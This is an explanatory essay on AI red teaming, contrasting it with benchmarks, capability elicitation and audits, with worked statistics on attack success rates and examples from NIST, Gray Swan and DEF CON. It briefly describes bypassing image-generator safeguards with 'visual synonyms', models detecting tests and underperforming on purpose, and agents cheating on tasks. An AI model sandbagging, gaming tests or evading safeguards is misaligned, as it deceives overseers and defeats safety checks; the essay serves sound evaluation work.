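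These are the testers' own accounts, and their managers might describe events differently. The participants were 26 on average, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and five did their work at universities. Researchers have few better options, because companies do most of this work in private. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had the same difficulty when they interviewed practitioners. They based their questions on datasets and articles that participants had published, so that people would be less likely to idealise what they had done, but a company's private exercise leaves no published record to use in this way. Any company with a launch date would have the incentive the study describes, though the study can't show how often bosses ask red teams to lose.

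Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, before the organisation has spent too much to change course. But one participant in their interviews said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults there, fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. Testers who join in the first month will know a lot about the training by the twelfth. The shop could use its own staff early on and bring in outside testers before launch.

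### Why testing moved earlier in 2026

By 2026, testing before launch had become too late for companies that train the most capable models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, observes that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. But a model can do damage before customers have it. Developers now use powerful agents in their own work, and in several cases agents have done things during testing or internal use that nobody intended.

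AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) described risks as emerging earlier now, during development, and judged that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the following month, sets out precautions for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in closed environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it guards against large-scale misuse and misaligned behaviour. Testing only the released product therefore misses the first two stages.

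The targets of red teaming have changed along with its timing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and red teamed its research environments, where it trains and tests its models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.

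OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company planned to release it. That requirement was meant for the future, but the incidents of 2026 made the problem immediate. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, included controls on training and internal use in its list of regulatory gaps.

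Outside evaluators are gaining access earlier too. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies have committed to giving them access similar to employees' across training, evaluation and deployment. GovAI wants these assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were beginning the work. Embedded evaluators may do some red teaming, but much of what their access allows, such as reading internal documents and talking to staff, involves no adversary.

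The shop doesn't train models, but it might let its own staff try the assistant on real orders in May, a month before launch. That would put real money at risk, so the first attack should take place in April.

### Which purposes need an adversary

The timing of a test should follow from its purpose, and red teaming can have several. OpenAI's white paper lists slightly different purposes in its abstract and main text. Together they cover finding new risks, testing safeguards, adding expert knowledge, supplying material for later measurements, and earning public trust through independent assessment. Of these, only testing safeguards against misuse clearly needs an adversary.

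A safeguard of that kind is meant to stop certain people, so testers have to behave like them. Red teamers working on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that people could get past its defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", a trick similar to asking for ketchup to get something that looks like blood. A tester who wasn't trying to get a forbidden picture would have had little reason to do this. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system.

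Testers can find new risks without acting as attackers. While testing the speech features of GPT-4o, red teamers noticed that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which a fraudster might exploit. Experts can also apply their knowledge without acting as attackers. The scientists who judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could write procedures for biological experiments were evaluating a capability.

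Red teaming can supply material for later measurements whether or not the testers played an adversary. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that its red teamers had written and had GPT-4 generate more like them. Another program then checked whether the language model that passed requests to the image generator had refused those that broke the rules or rewritten them adequately. This turned the red team's discoveries into a repeatable evaluation that OpenAI could run quickly and cheaply on later versions, without testers adapting their attempts as they went.

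Public trust depends on who does the testing and what they are free to publish. An aggressive attack by the company's own employees may find more faults than a mild review by outsiders, yet do less to convince the public. If a company mainly wants trust, an audit may serve it better, and a red team hired mainly to improve the company's reputation risks being called "security theater".

### DEF CON 2023: findings or public education?

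The red teaming contest at DEF CON in 2023 gave each of its roughly 2,200 participants 50 minutes on set challenges, or about 1,800 hours of testing in total. OpenAI's 50 outside experts on GPT-4 spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, so the two exercises may have involved a similar amount of work.

An expert who spends thirty hours testing a model can build on what they learned in earlier hours, while every visitor at DEF CON started from nothing. Feffer and colleagues found that people with as little time as these visitors had tend to repeat the easiest failures. The contest exposed problems but did not lead any developer to withhold a model.

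Organisers of a public contest also have to be careful with its best discoveries. OpenAI's white paper warns that revealing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can help people who want to misuse the model. Organisers can hardly keep such a discovery quiet when it is made in a hall full of hackers, as they could if only fifty people under contract knew about it.

The contest therefore probably served mainly to educate the public. A couple of thousand people saw for themselves how a chatbot fails, and some may have gone on to do this work professionally. The contest could also show how easily an untrained person can make a chatbot fail within an hour, which a small group of experts can't show. That evidence is useful to a company worried about casual mischief, but nearly irrelevant to one worried about a patient criminal.

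### A decision, and a result that would change it

Before testing starts, the organisers should write down which decision the result will inform and what result would change it. OpenAI's white paper similarly ends by calling for developers to pair red teaming with thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold people accountable for the risks it finds. Apollo Research fears that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

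The shop might write: "We will use this test to decide whether to launch on 1 October. If the testers get more than $500 in false refunds within 40 hours, or if the fraud desk misses more than half of their successful attempts, we will postpone the launch and lower the cap." It should agree on these figures in advance, because $700 can seem small on the fifth day of a test, with the launch approaching.

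An exploratory search can't have a figure like this, because nobody knows what it will find, but the shop can still commit in advance to acting on the results. It could promise to write a new test for each serious fault, or to change the refund policy wherever the testers find a case the policy doesn't cover. If the managers can't think of any result that would change what they do, they may still want the exercise as staff training or publicity, and they should pay for it from the training or publicity budget.

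## Telling red teaming from model evaluation

Many people who test AI treat red teaming as one kind of evaluation, so a buyer may reasonably ask why the two need separate names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, lists red teaming among methods for analysing and evaluating risk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* presents it as one part of a wider range of evaluations.

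In the broad sense of "evaluation", they are right, though the safety report's list also includes benchmarks, audits and impact assessments.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the methods more sharply. A benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks, whereas red teams "can adapt their evaluations to the specific system being tested". This difference affects what the testers do and what the shop can conclude from their results.

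### Search and measurement

Suppose evaluators write 520 fraudulent refund requests and a rule for scoring the assistant's replies, and settle both before they see any replies. If the reply to request 300 suggests a weakness, they record its score and go on to request 301, because changing the list halfway would distort the overall score. Next month someone else can run the same requests on a new version of the assistant and see whether the overall score has changed.

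A red team would drop everything else and pursue the hint. It abandons whatever doesn't work, so its attempts are a deliberately unrepresentative sample of what customers do. It produces the steps by which a dishonest customer could take $300. The benchmark would contain those steps only if its writers had already thought of them.

Inconsistent results are a bigger problem for model evaluation than for red teaming. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's findings depend on its members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use, and that researchers doubt whether red teaming gives reproducible results. This is a nuisance when the aim is to find flaws, but a flaw that one team finds is still real if another team misses it. An evaluation is meant to measure how often the model fails, so if it gives failure rates of 3 percent and 12 percent for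 the same assistant, the shop can't use either figure.

A buyer can usually tell which service a supplier is offering by asking what the testers do when an attempt nearly works.

### The confusion with capability elicitation

Capability elicitation means testing an AI system, with no adversary involved, to find out what it can do. CSET calls the distinction between capability elicitation and red teaming "particularly unclear", and people often use the two terms interchangeably.

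Elicitation is easy to mistake for red teaming because it is often adaptive too. Engineers who want to know whether the refund assistant can spot a forged receipt might try a dozen versions of its instructions, give it a tool for enlarging photographs and keep whatever helps. Nobody opposes them, since the shop also wants the assistant to perform as well as possible. They can then keep the best setup unchanged and score the assistant on a set of real and forged receipts, which is an evaluation in the narrow sense.

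Elicitation and red teaming for a dangerous capability may involve the same model and even the same questions. Elicitation tests whether the model has the knowledge, so testers should use a version without safeguards, while red teaming tests whether an adversary could get that knowledge out, so the safeguards should be in place. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. Otherwise, if the guarded model gives useless answers, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the model lacked the knowledge. CSET also suggests measuring how much testers have to change a prompt to get past each version's defences. Finding out whether the answers would help a person do anything calls for a controlled trial in which only some participants get the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)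 covers such trials.

Elicitation becomes red teaming when the model may be hiding an ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Evaluators who suspect a model of underperforming on purpose are dealing with an adversary and have to search for conditions in which the ability appears.

CSET also argues that current red teaming of language models can't provide firm assurances of safety or quantify risk. Companies still often publish numbers from it, and buyers have to decide what they mean.

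### What an attack success rate estimates

The most common of these numbers is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two such rates can be compared. In its hypothetical example, a team's new attack method succeeds 65 percent of the time, and an older method 40 percent. These rates correctly describe the team's tests, but anyone who concludes that the new method is better is also making a claim about attacks that nobody has run. The rates are then estimates of some underlying quantity, and the comparison is sound only if two conditions hold.

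First, both rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Their analogy for violating it is a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding patients wouldn't fix. Second, each rate must validly measure its quantity, and that validity depends on the test requests and on whoever judges the replies.

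To define an attack success rate, researchers have to say what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and what conditions the attacker faces, including access and resources. They also have to say how they combine repeated tries at one goal, which published studies often leave unclear. The rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If a tester requests the same improper refund fifty times and gets it once, one researcher might count attempts and record a success rate of 2 percent, while another might count goals and record 100 percent.

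### One try and the best of fifty

Suppose a particular refund scam has a 1 percent chance of working on each try, and the outcome of one try doesn't affect the others. Each try fails with probability 0.99, so all fifty fail with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one success is about 39 percent.

The figures of 1 percent and 39 percent are both correct for this assistant, but they measure different quantities. If last year's supplier reported the result of one try and this year's reports the best of fifty, the shop may think its assistant has become far less safe when it hasn't changed.

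Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method had a success rate of 89 percent and the second had 31 percent. But the researchers who ran the comparison had generated 392 responses to each harmful request for the first method and picked the most promising one to judge, while they had generated only one response per request for the second. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1 percent chance per try succeeds at least once about 98 percent of the time.

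Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models to test how much repetition alone could raise the success rate of harmful requests. They generated 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. At nearly every setting, about 20 percent of requests succeeded when the researchers counted one response per request. When they instead counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Because the models are old, the results are useful for understanding how counting affects success rates but are weak evidence about the safety of current models.

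The more random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single try. Over 49 tries, however, the small chances added up to a greater chance of at least one success.

An example with 100 imaginary refund scams shows the effect. At one shop, every scam has a 1 percent chance of working each time. At another, one scam always works and the other 99 never do. The success rate for a single try is 1 percent at both shops. After fifty tries at each scam, the share that have worked at least once is about 39 percent at the first shop and still 1 percent at the second. Converting a single-try rate into a best-of-fifty rate therefore requires knowing how the chances vary across scams.

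Chouldechova and colleagues then reexamined a large study that compared 17 attack methods. The study gave each method about fifty tries per request but made the plain request only once as a baseline. On the smaller Llama 2 model, they made each of the study's 160 plain requests fifty times with highly random sampling, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88 percent on that model in the original study, and most of the others had stayed below 60 percent. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks may have come from repeated tries.

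The shop should choose between the two figures based on how many attempts an adversary can make. If a dishonest customer can keep trying, the best of fifty is the more relevant figure. If the shop blocks an account after three rejected claims, the scam that works 1 percent of the time has only about a 3 percent chance of working before the block, though a customer with many accounts would have a better chance.

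### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Two rates can refer to the same quantity and still measure it badly, for example because the test requests were poorly chosen. The study of 17 methods based its "harmful" requests on AI companies' usage policies, but one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that any reasonable reading of those policies would forbid this. They also checked ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered the last two would have looked less safe.

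The judge is the other common source of error. It is often another AI model, which overlooks some successful attacks and wrongly flags some harmless replies. On average, the rate it reports will be:

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless replies it flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The judge's errors alone produce reported rates of about 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other. This would happen if the judge caught 76 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the harmless replies on the first system, but caught 90 percent and wrongly flagged 30 percent on the second.

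Such errors can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a judge that followed simple rules gave an attack a success rate of 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64 percent and 36 percent. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. A buyer comparing two suppliers' assistants should ask for the same breakdown.

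These objections don't apply to every red team. As Chouldechova and colleagues say, some teams only want to show that a failure is possible or to discover problems nobody had anticipated. A team that demonstrates one way to steal $300 doesn't need to measure how often the attack succeeds, but if it publishes a success rate, that rate needs to be valid.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the refund assistant refuses all 520 of the evaluators' fraudulent requests. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, has the same number of items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how strong a conclusion a result like this can support.

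If the assistant's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in 520 tests is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.57 percent, or one in 174. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so the shop can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than this. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

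The clean result is useful because it makes a failure rate of 2 percent very implausible. But observing no failures in the test is still compatible with about 57 improper refunds a year if the shop receives 10,000 fraudulent requests a year that resemble the test.

Kaur also calculates how far a result should change someone's mind. The calculation assumes that the assistant is either a riskier one that fails 0.1 percent of the time or a safer one that fails 0.05 percent of the time. Kaur chose to halve the rate because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result with the riskier assistant, divided by its probability with the safer one. A ratio above 1 favours the riskier assistant, a ratio below 1 favours the safer one, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

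For a clean result, the ratio is 0.999⁵²⁰ divided by 0.9995⁵²⁰. For exactly one failure, each probability is 520 × p × (1 − p)⁵¹⁹, because the failure could have occurred on any of the 520 tests.

| Result of 520 tests | Probability if the rate is 0.1% | Probability if the rate is 0.05% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| Exactly one failure | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |

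If the managers initially thought the two possibilities were equally likely, neither result should change their minds much. A clean result should lower the probability they give the riskier assistant from 50 percent to about 44 percent, and one failure should raise it to about 61 percent.

More tests would help, up to a point. The shop would need about 4,600 tests without a failure to shift the odds between these two rates by a factor of ten, and about 9,200 to shift them by a factor of a hundred. If the rates were ten times lower, a hundredfold shift would take about 92,000 tests. Kaur bases the required shift on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold shift before approving the release. No affordable benchmark can shift the odds enough for very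 rare and very serious harms, so Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

Benchmarks give much stronger evidence about common failures. If the two possible failure rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean result on 520 tests favours the safer assistant by a factor of nearly 14. Even a single failure favours the safer assistant, by a factor of about 7, because the riskier one would have failed about five times on average. Kaur uses this part of the argument against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

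A single failure is therefore often weak evidence about how frequently a system fails, but much stronger evidence that it can fail at all. If the testers can reproduce the failure, and their checks would raise a false alarm only once in a hundred cases, then by Kaur's reasoning the finding favours "it can happen" over "it can't" by 100 to 1. A clean result barely bears on that question, since a rare failure would usually stay hidden. Kaur warns against comparing this 100 with the 0.77 in the table, because the two numbers measure support for different claims. CSET also concludes, without the arithmetic, that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there isn't one.

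### How many trials a red team has run

All of these calculations assume that the tests are approximately independent, but in real benchmarks they often aren't. A benchmark may consist of a few dozen ideas, each reworded several times, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction, which is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar tests and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 520 refund requests come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the requests carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where the grouping matters.

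Red teamers deliberately break the assumption that attempts are independent, since they base each attempt on the last. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred such probes has completed one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person, or at least with nothing carried over from the first trial. If the shop's red team makes 200 attempts in 40 hours and steals nothing, the managers mustn't put 200 into the formula for a clean result, because they have learned only that one team failed once.

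Developers can also lose track of what they are counting when they generate several responses to each prompt. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published about Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic generated five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is about 1.2 percent of the prompts. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate among all 1,640 responses.

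Even independent tests may not resemble what a system will face in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Benchmarks of attacks ought to differ from ordinary conversation, and Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without some reason to think that the tests resemble real use, finding no failures in testing doesn't establish an upper limit on the system's failure rate in use.

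### Attacks that work on everything

The red team with the highest success rate isn't necessarily the best one. A team that has the manager's password could steal from a well-designed assistant as easily as from a bad one. The shop might learn something about its passwords from the theft, but it wouldn't learn which assistant to choose.

Kaur makes this precise by comparing the probability that a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model with the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If both are 90 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1 after a success (0.9 ÷ 0.9) and 1 after a failure (0.1 ÷ 0.1), so neither result should change what the managers believe about the model.

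If the procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, which favours the acceptable model by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean tests to provide as much evidence about the two rates in the table above. If the probabilities are instead 90 and 85 percent, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that single one. An attack success rate can't distinguish these cases because it gives only one of the two probabilities.

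Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are difficult to estimate. To estimate the first, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the problem. The shop could plant a flaw in a copy of its assistant and see whether the red team finds it without being told about it. If the team misses it, its failure to break the real assistant means very little. Kaur says that AI laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The second probability is even harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would also make the calculation too optimistic.

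### Automated attackers

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that automation blurs the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, because AI models now write many of the attacks and judge the results. However, the test for red teaming, whether the attacker adapts in pursuit of an adversary's goal, applies to programs as well as people.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, combines red teaming and model evaluation. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier replies and can change tactics, while the defender treats every round as a fresh conversation. Between 0 and 1 percent of attacks succeeded on the first turn, compared with between 8.3 and 19.0 percent within 15 rounds.

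Some of the increase could come from the extra tries rather than from adaptation. At a 1 percent chance per try, 15 independent tries with no adaptation would succeed at least once about 14 percent of the time. But if the chance on the first turn was close to zero, repetition would explain very little of the increase. A fairer comparison would also give a non-adaptive attacker 15 tries.

The researchers also pooled the results from three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker did. So one automated attacker's failure is weak evidence that another would fail too.

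Each run of this benchmark is a search because the attacker adapts to the defender, but the final score is still a measurement because every defender faces the same scenarios, attackers, number of rounds and scoring rule. Saving the successful attacks and only replaying them would no longer be red teaming. A red team looking for failures ought to improve its attacker as it goes, but doing so halfway through the benchmark would make the scores impossible to compare.

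### Red team attacks frozen into benchmarks

Saving and replaying attacks has become a business. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, gets the attacks for its tests from public red teaming contests. It has held 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

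The contestants are red teaming because they invent attacks and adapt them to the model's replies. Gray Swan is evaluating when it puts those attacks into a benchmark and runs it on each new model. Its chemical weapons benchmark, for example, estimates how likely a single attempt is to get past a model's safeguards. The figure was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Both figures are for one try on the same benchmark, so comparing them doesn't set one model's single-try result against another's best of many. The comparison could still be off if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other.

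The tracker also includes an evaluation that needs no attacker. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

Fixed attacks become less useful as developers learn to defend against them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which should slow this decline. In a December 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Andy Zou warned that benchmarks with fixed behaviours and attacks that don't adapt can create a false sense of security. He had a commercial interest, since he was introducing his company's contests, but NIST makes a similar point in its analysis of a red teaming competition it studied with Gray Swan, describing models as increasingly robust to known, static attacks. NIST also found that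 attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models could therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 illustrates how hard it is to interpret a rate produced by a search. Over twelve days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

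If every message had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, a contestant who sent 100 messages would have had about a 94 percent chance of at least one break. The average contestant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything. Some contestants must have been much better than others or a minority must have sent most of the messages, and probably both. The successful contestants averaged 133 breaks each, so many of them may have found something that worked and reused it. The 2.8 percent rate, though accurate for the contest as a whole, therefore doesn't describe any particular attacker's chances.

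### NIST's three-level pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) has tried running three levels of testing side by side. According to the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress tests the application, and field testing examines how people engage with AI in regular use. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

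The applications had to handle one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning travel. NIST chose these harmless tasks to stand in for serious ones. A plot spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

The instructions and prompts in NIST (2025) show how the levels differed. In model testing, every meal planner received the same eight prompts, including a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs that took account of a nut allergy. The red teamers had no script and were told to "break" the application's guardrails, for example by getting it to include an allergenic ingredient in a recipe. Afterwards, they were asked in a questionnaire whether they'd had to adapt their strategy. Field testers were asked to plan a meal that suited their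 own diet and to continue until they had the information they needed.

NIST's definition of red teaming covers more than imitating an adversary, since its glossary includes "stress testing by human testers". The spoiler task suggests an adversary who wants information that the application should withhold. The travel task, in which testers tried to get false directions, suggests one less readily, because few people would want them. By the stricter definition, the travel task was a stress test rather than red teaming.

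Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations from the pilot. In a set of calibrated judgements, they judged 49 times that the application had broken its rules and 218 times that it had not. In a larger, uncalibrated set, they found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times and were unable to determine the answer 111 times. These totals combine all three levels, so they are not failure rates for ordinary users.

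NIST also combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. Within each row, however, the worst score came from a different level: red teaming for travel, field testing for television and model testing for meals. A buyer who relied on model testing alone would have thought application A nearly faultless, and one who relied on red teaming alone would have missed most of the problems with application C.

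This is suggestive, but there are only three examples, and the model testing score for the television task rests on three prompts. The levels also measure slightly different things, because the scores for red teaming and field testing include the testers' opinions, while model testing had no human testers. On the annotators' labels alone, the television application scores 3.75 in red teaming and 3.58 in field testing, which makes red teaming the worst level. With the testers' opinions included, field testing had scored worst because users were dissatisfied. Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates can be compared only if both refer to comparable quantities, and the same condition applies to these scores.

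A separate red teaming event in the same programme produced a different kind of result, a count of discoveries. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia in October 2024 and found 139 new ways to make them fail. NIST didn't publish the study. The researchers would probably have found more with a third day, and the count can't be used to estimate how often the systems fail in ordinary use.

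NIST added field testing to answer that question. It says that a large number of ordinary interactions can reveal what content people were exposed to, and how often and for whom the result was good or bad. *Reality Check* similarly recommends using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to determine their extent in regular use. If the shop's red team discovers that the assistant pays twice when a customer changes language halfway through a claim, the shop should fix the fault at once. It would then have to check its real conversations to find out how many customers had already been paid twice.

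## Telling red teaming from an audit

Before the shop's bank agrees to process automatic refunds, it may want to know whether the shop has them under control. For that it needs an audit, in which someone who gains nothing from a favourable answer reaches a conclusion about the controls. A successful attack or a benchmark score would not settle the question.

### The steps of an audit

An audit can cover more than compliance with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the term so that an auditor may also verify an organisation's claims about itself.

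An auditor starts with criteria. For the refund assistant, these might be that a person approves every refund over $100, the system records who approved it, and the fraud desk reviews every alert within a day. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust their methods and scope as problems emerge, but relaxing the one-day rule after seeing the fraud desk's backlog would make the audit's conclusion worthless. A red team starts with a goal, such as obtaining $5,000 in false refunds, and is free to exploit anything the rules don't cover.

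The auditor must also be independent. An auditor who helped improve the fraud desk would be examining their own work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between the industry and auditing. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A red team, by contrast, can include the engineer who wrote the refund tool, and can work alongside the defenders, which Majumdar and colleagues call purple teaming.

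The auditor then gathers evidence, which has to represent how the shop normally operates. The auditor might sample 60 of the 900 refunds over $100 that the shop paid in September, look for an approval for each one and interview the fraud desk. A red team doesn't need a representative sample, because a single successful theft is enough to show that theft is possible.

The auditor then compares the evidence with the criteria. If 57 of the 60 refunds have an approval, the shop has broken its first rule, whether or not anyone stole anything. But suppose a red team gets $240 by claiming it in three parts of $80. Each part is under the cap, so if no alert goes off, the shop's records will satisfy all three criteria. The auditor would correctly find that the shop followed its rules, even though the red team had shown that those rules don't stop a thief.

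Finally, an auditor reports to someone outside the audited organization, while a red team normally reports to the people who can fix the faults. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit report to give the scope, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning, with sensitive details removed from any public version. Auditors also stake their reputation on the conclusion. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, recalls that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books.

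Enron's investors had relied on that signature. Even an honest audit may give less assurance than readers think, a problem known as the "expectations gap". The bank might take a favourable report to mean that nobody is defrauding the shop, when the auditor checked only three controls.

### Wood and Duggan's warning

According to Feffer and colleagues, Bradley Wood and Ruth Duggan stated that red teaming "is not an audit" and warned that treating it as one could lead people to share less information about possible vulnerabilities. Wood and Duggan worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US national security laboratory whose red team assessed computer systems for government agencies and large companies. Their paper, *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), described their experience of red teaming five government research projects.

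Sandia National Laboratories' way of working explains the concern. Its *Information Design Assurance Red Team* describes how testers build profiles of the likely attackers, including their motivation and tolerance for risk. The testers identify "nightmare consequences" and search for weaknesses that could lead to them. Although they think like adversaries, they work cooperatively with the staff, who hand over documents and explain the system. An engineer at the shop could save the testers days by admitting that nobody has ever checked what happens when two claims arrive at once, but might keep quiet if the remark were going into a report for the bank.

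Duggan later led the team. Sandia National Laboratories' news release *Keep telling yourself* quotes her as saying, "We found specific weaknesses in every system." Every system would therefore have failed an audit that required the red team to find nothing. Staff who thought they were facing such an audit would have had good reason to hide what they knew.

In an old fact sheet, *Assessment Choices*, Sandia National Laboratories advised clients to choose between a security audit and a red team according to what they needed to know. It recommended an audit for checking systems and policies against a standard, and a red team for a custom or critical system that faces capable or adaptive adversaries. Sandia was promoting its own red teams, and said it rarely audited well-defined systems itself. Where there were many such systems, it had designed compliance checks and trained other people to carry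 them out. The same division of labour would suit a refund assistant that 400 shops use. One red team could attack the product, and local auditors could check each shop's settings against a common standard.

### Whether the warning holds for AI developers

Sandia's red team gave its results to the owners of the systems it tested. The results of AI red teaming also matter to the public, which bears much of the risk. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) observed that people were increasingly proposing red teaming as an answer to concerns about AI, and recommended ways to use it to hold developers accountable. Outsiders can't do that if only a developer's engineers see the results. But Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing everything wouldn't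 work either.

Wood and Duggan's reason still applies to the people who know where the weaknesses are, and they may have more to lose now, because a careless remark could delay the launch of a product worth billions or help a regulator build a case. But the name of the exercise gives them little protection, because people hold back when a finding could harm them. The managers described in Ren and colleagues' interviews restrained their red teams even though the exercises were not audits.

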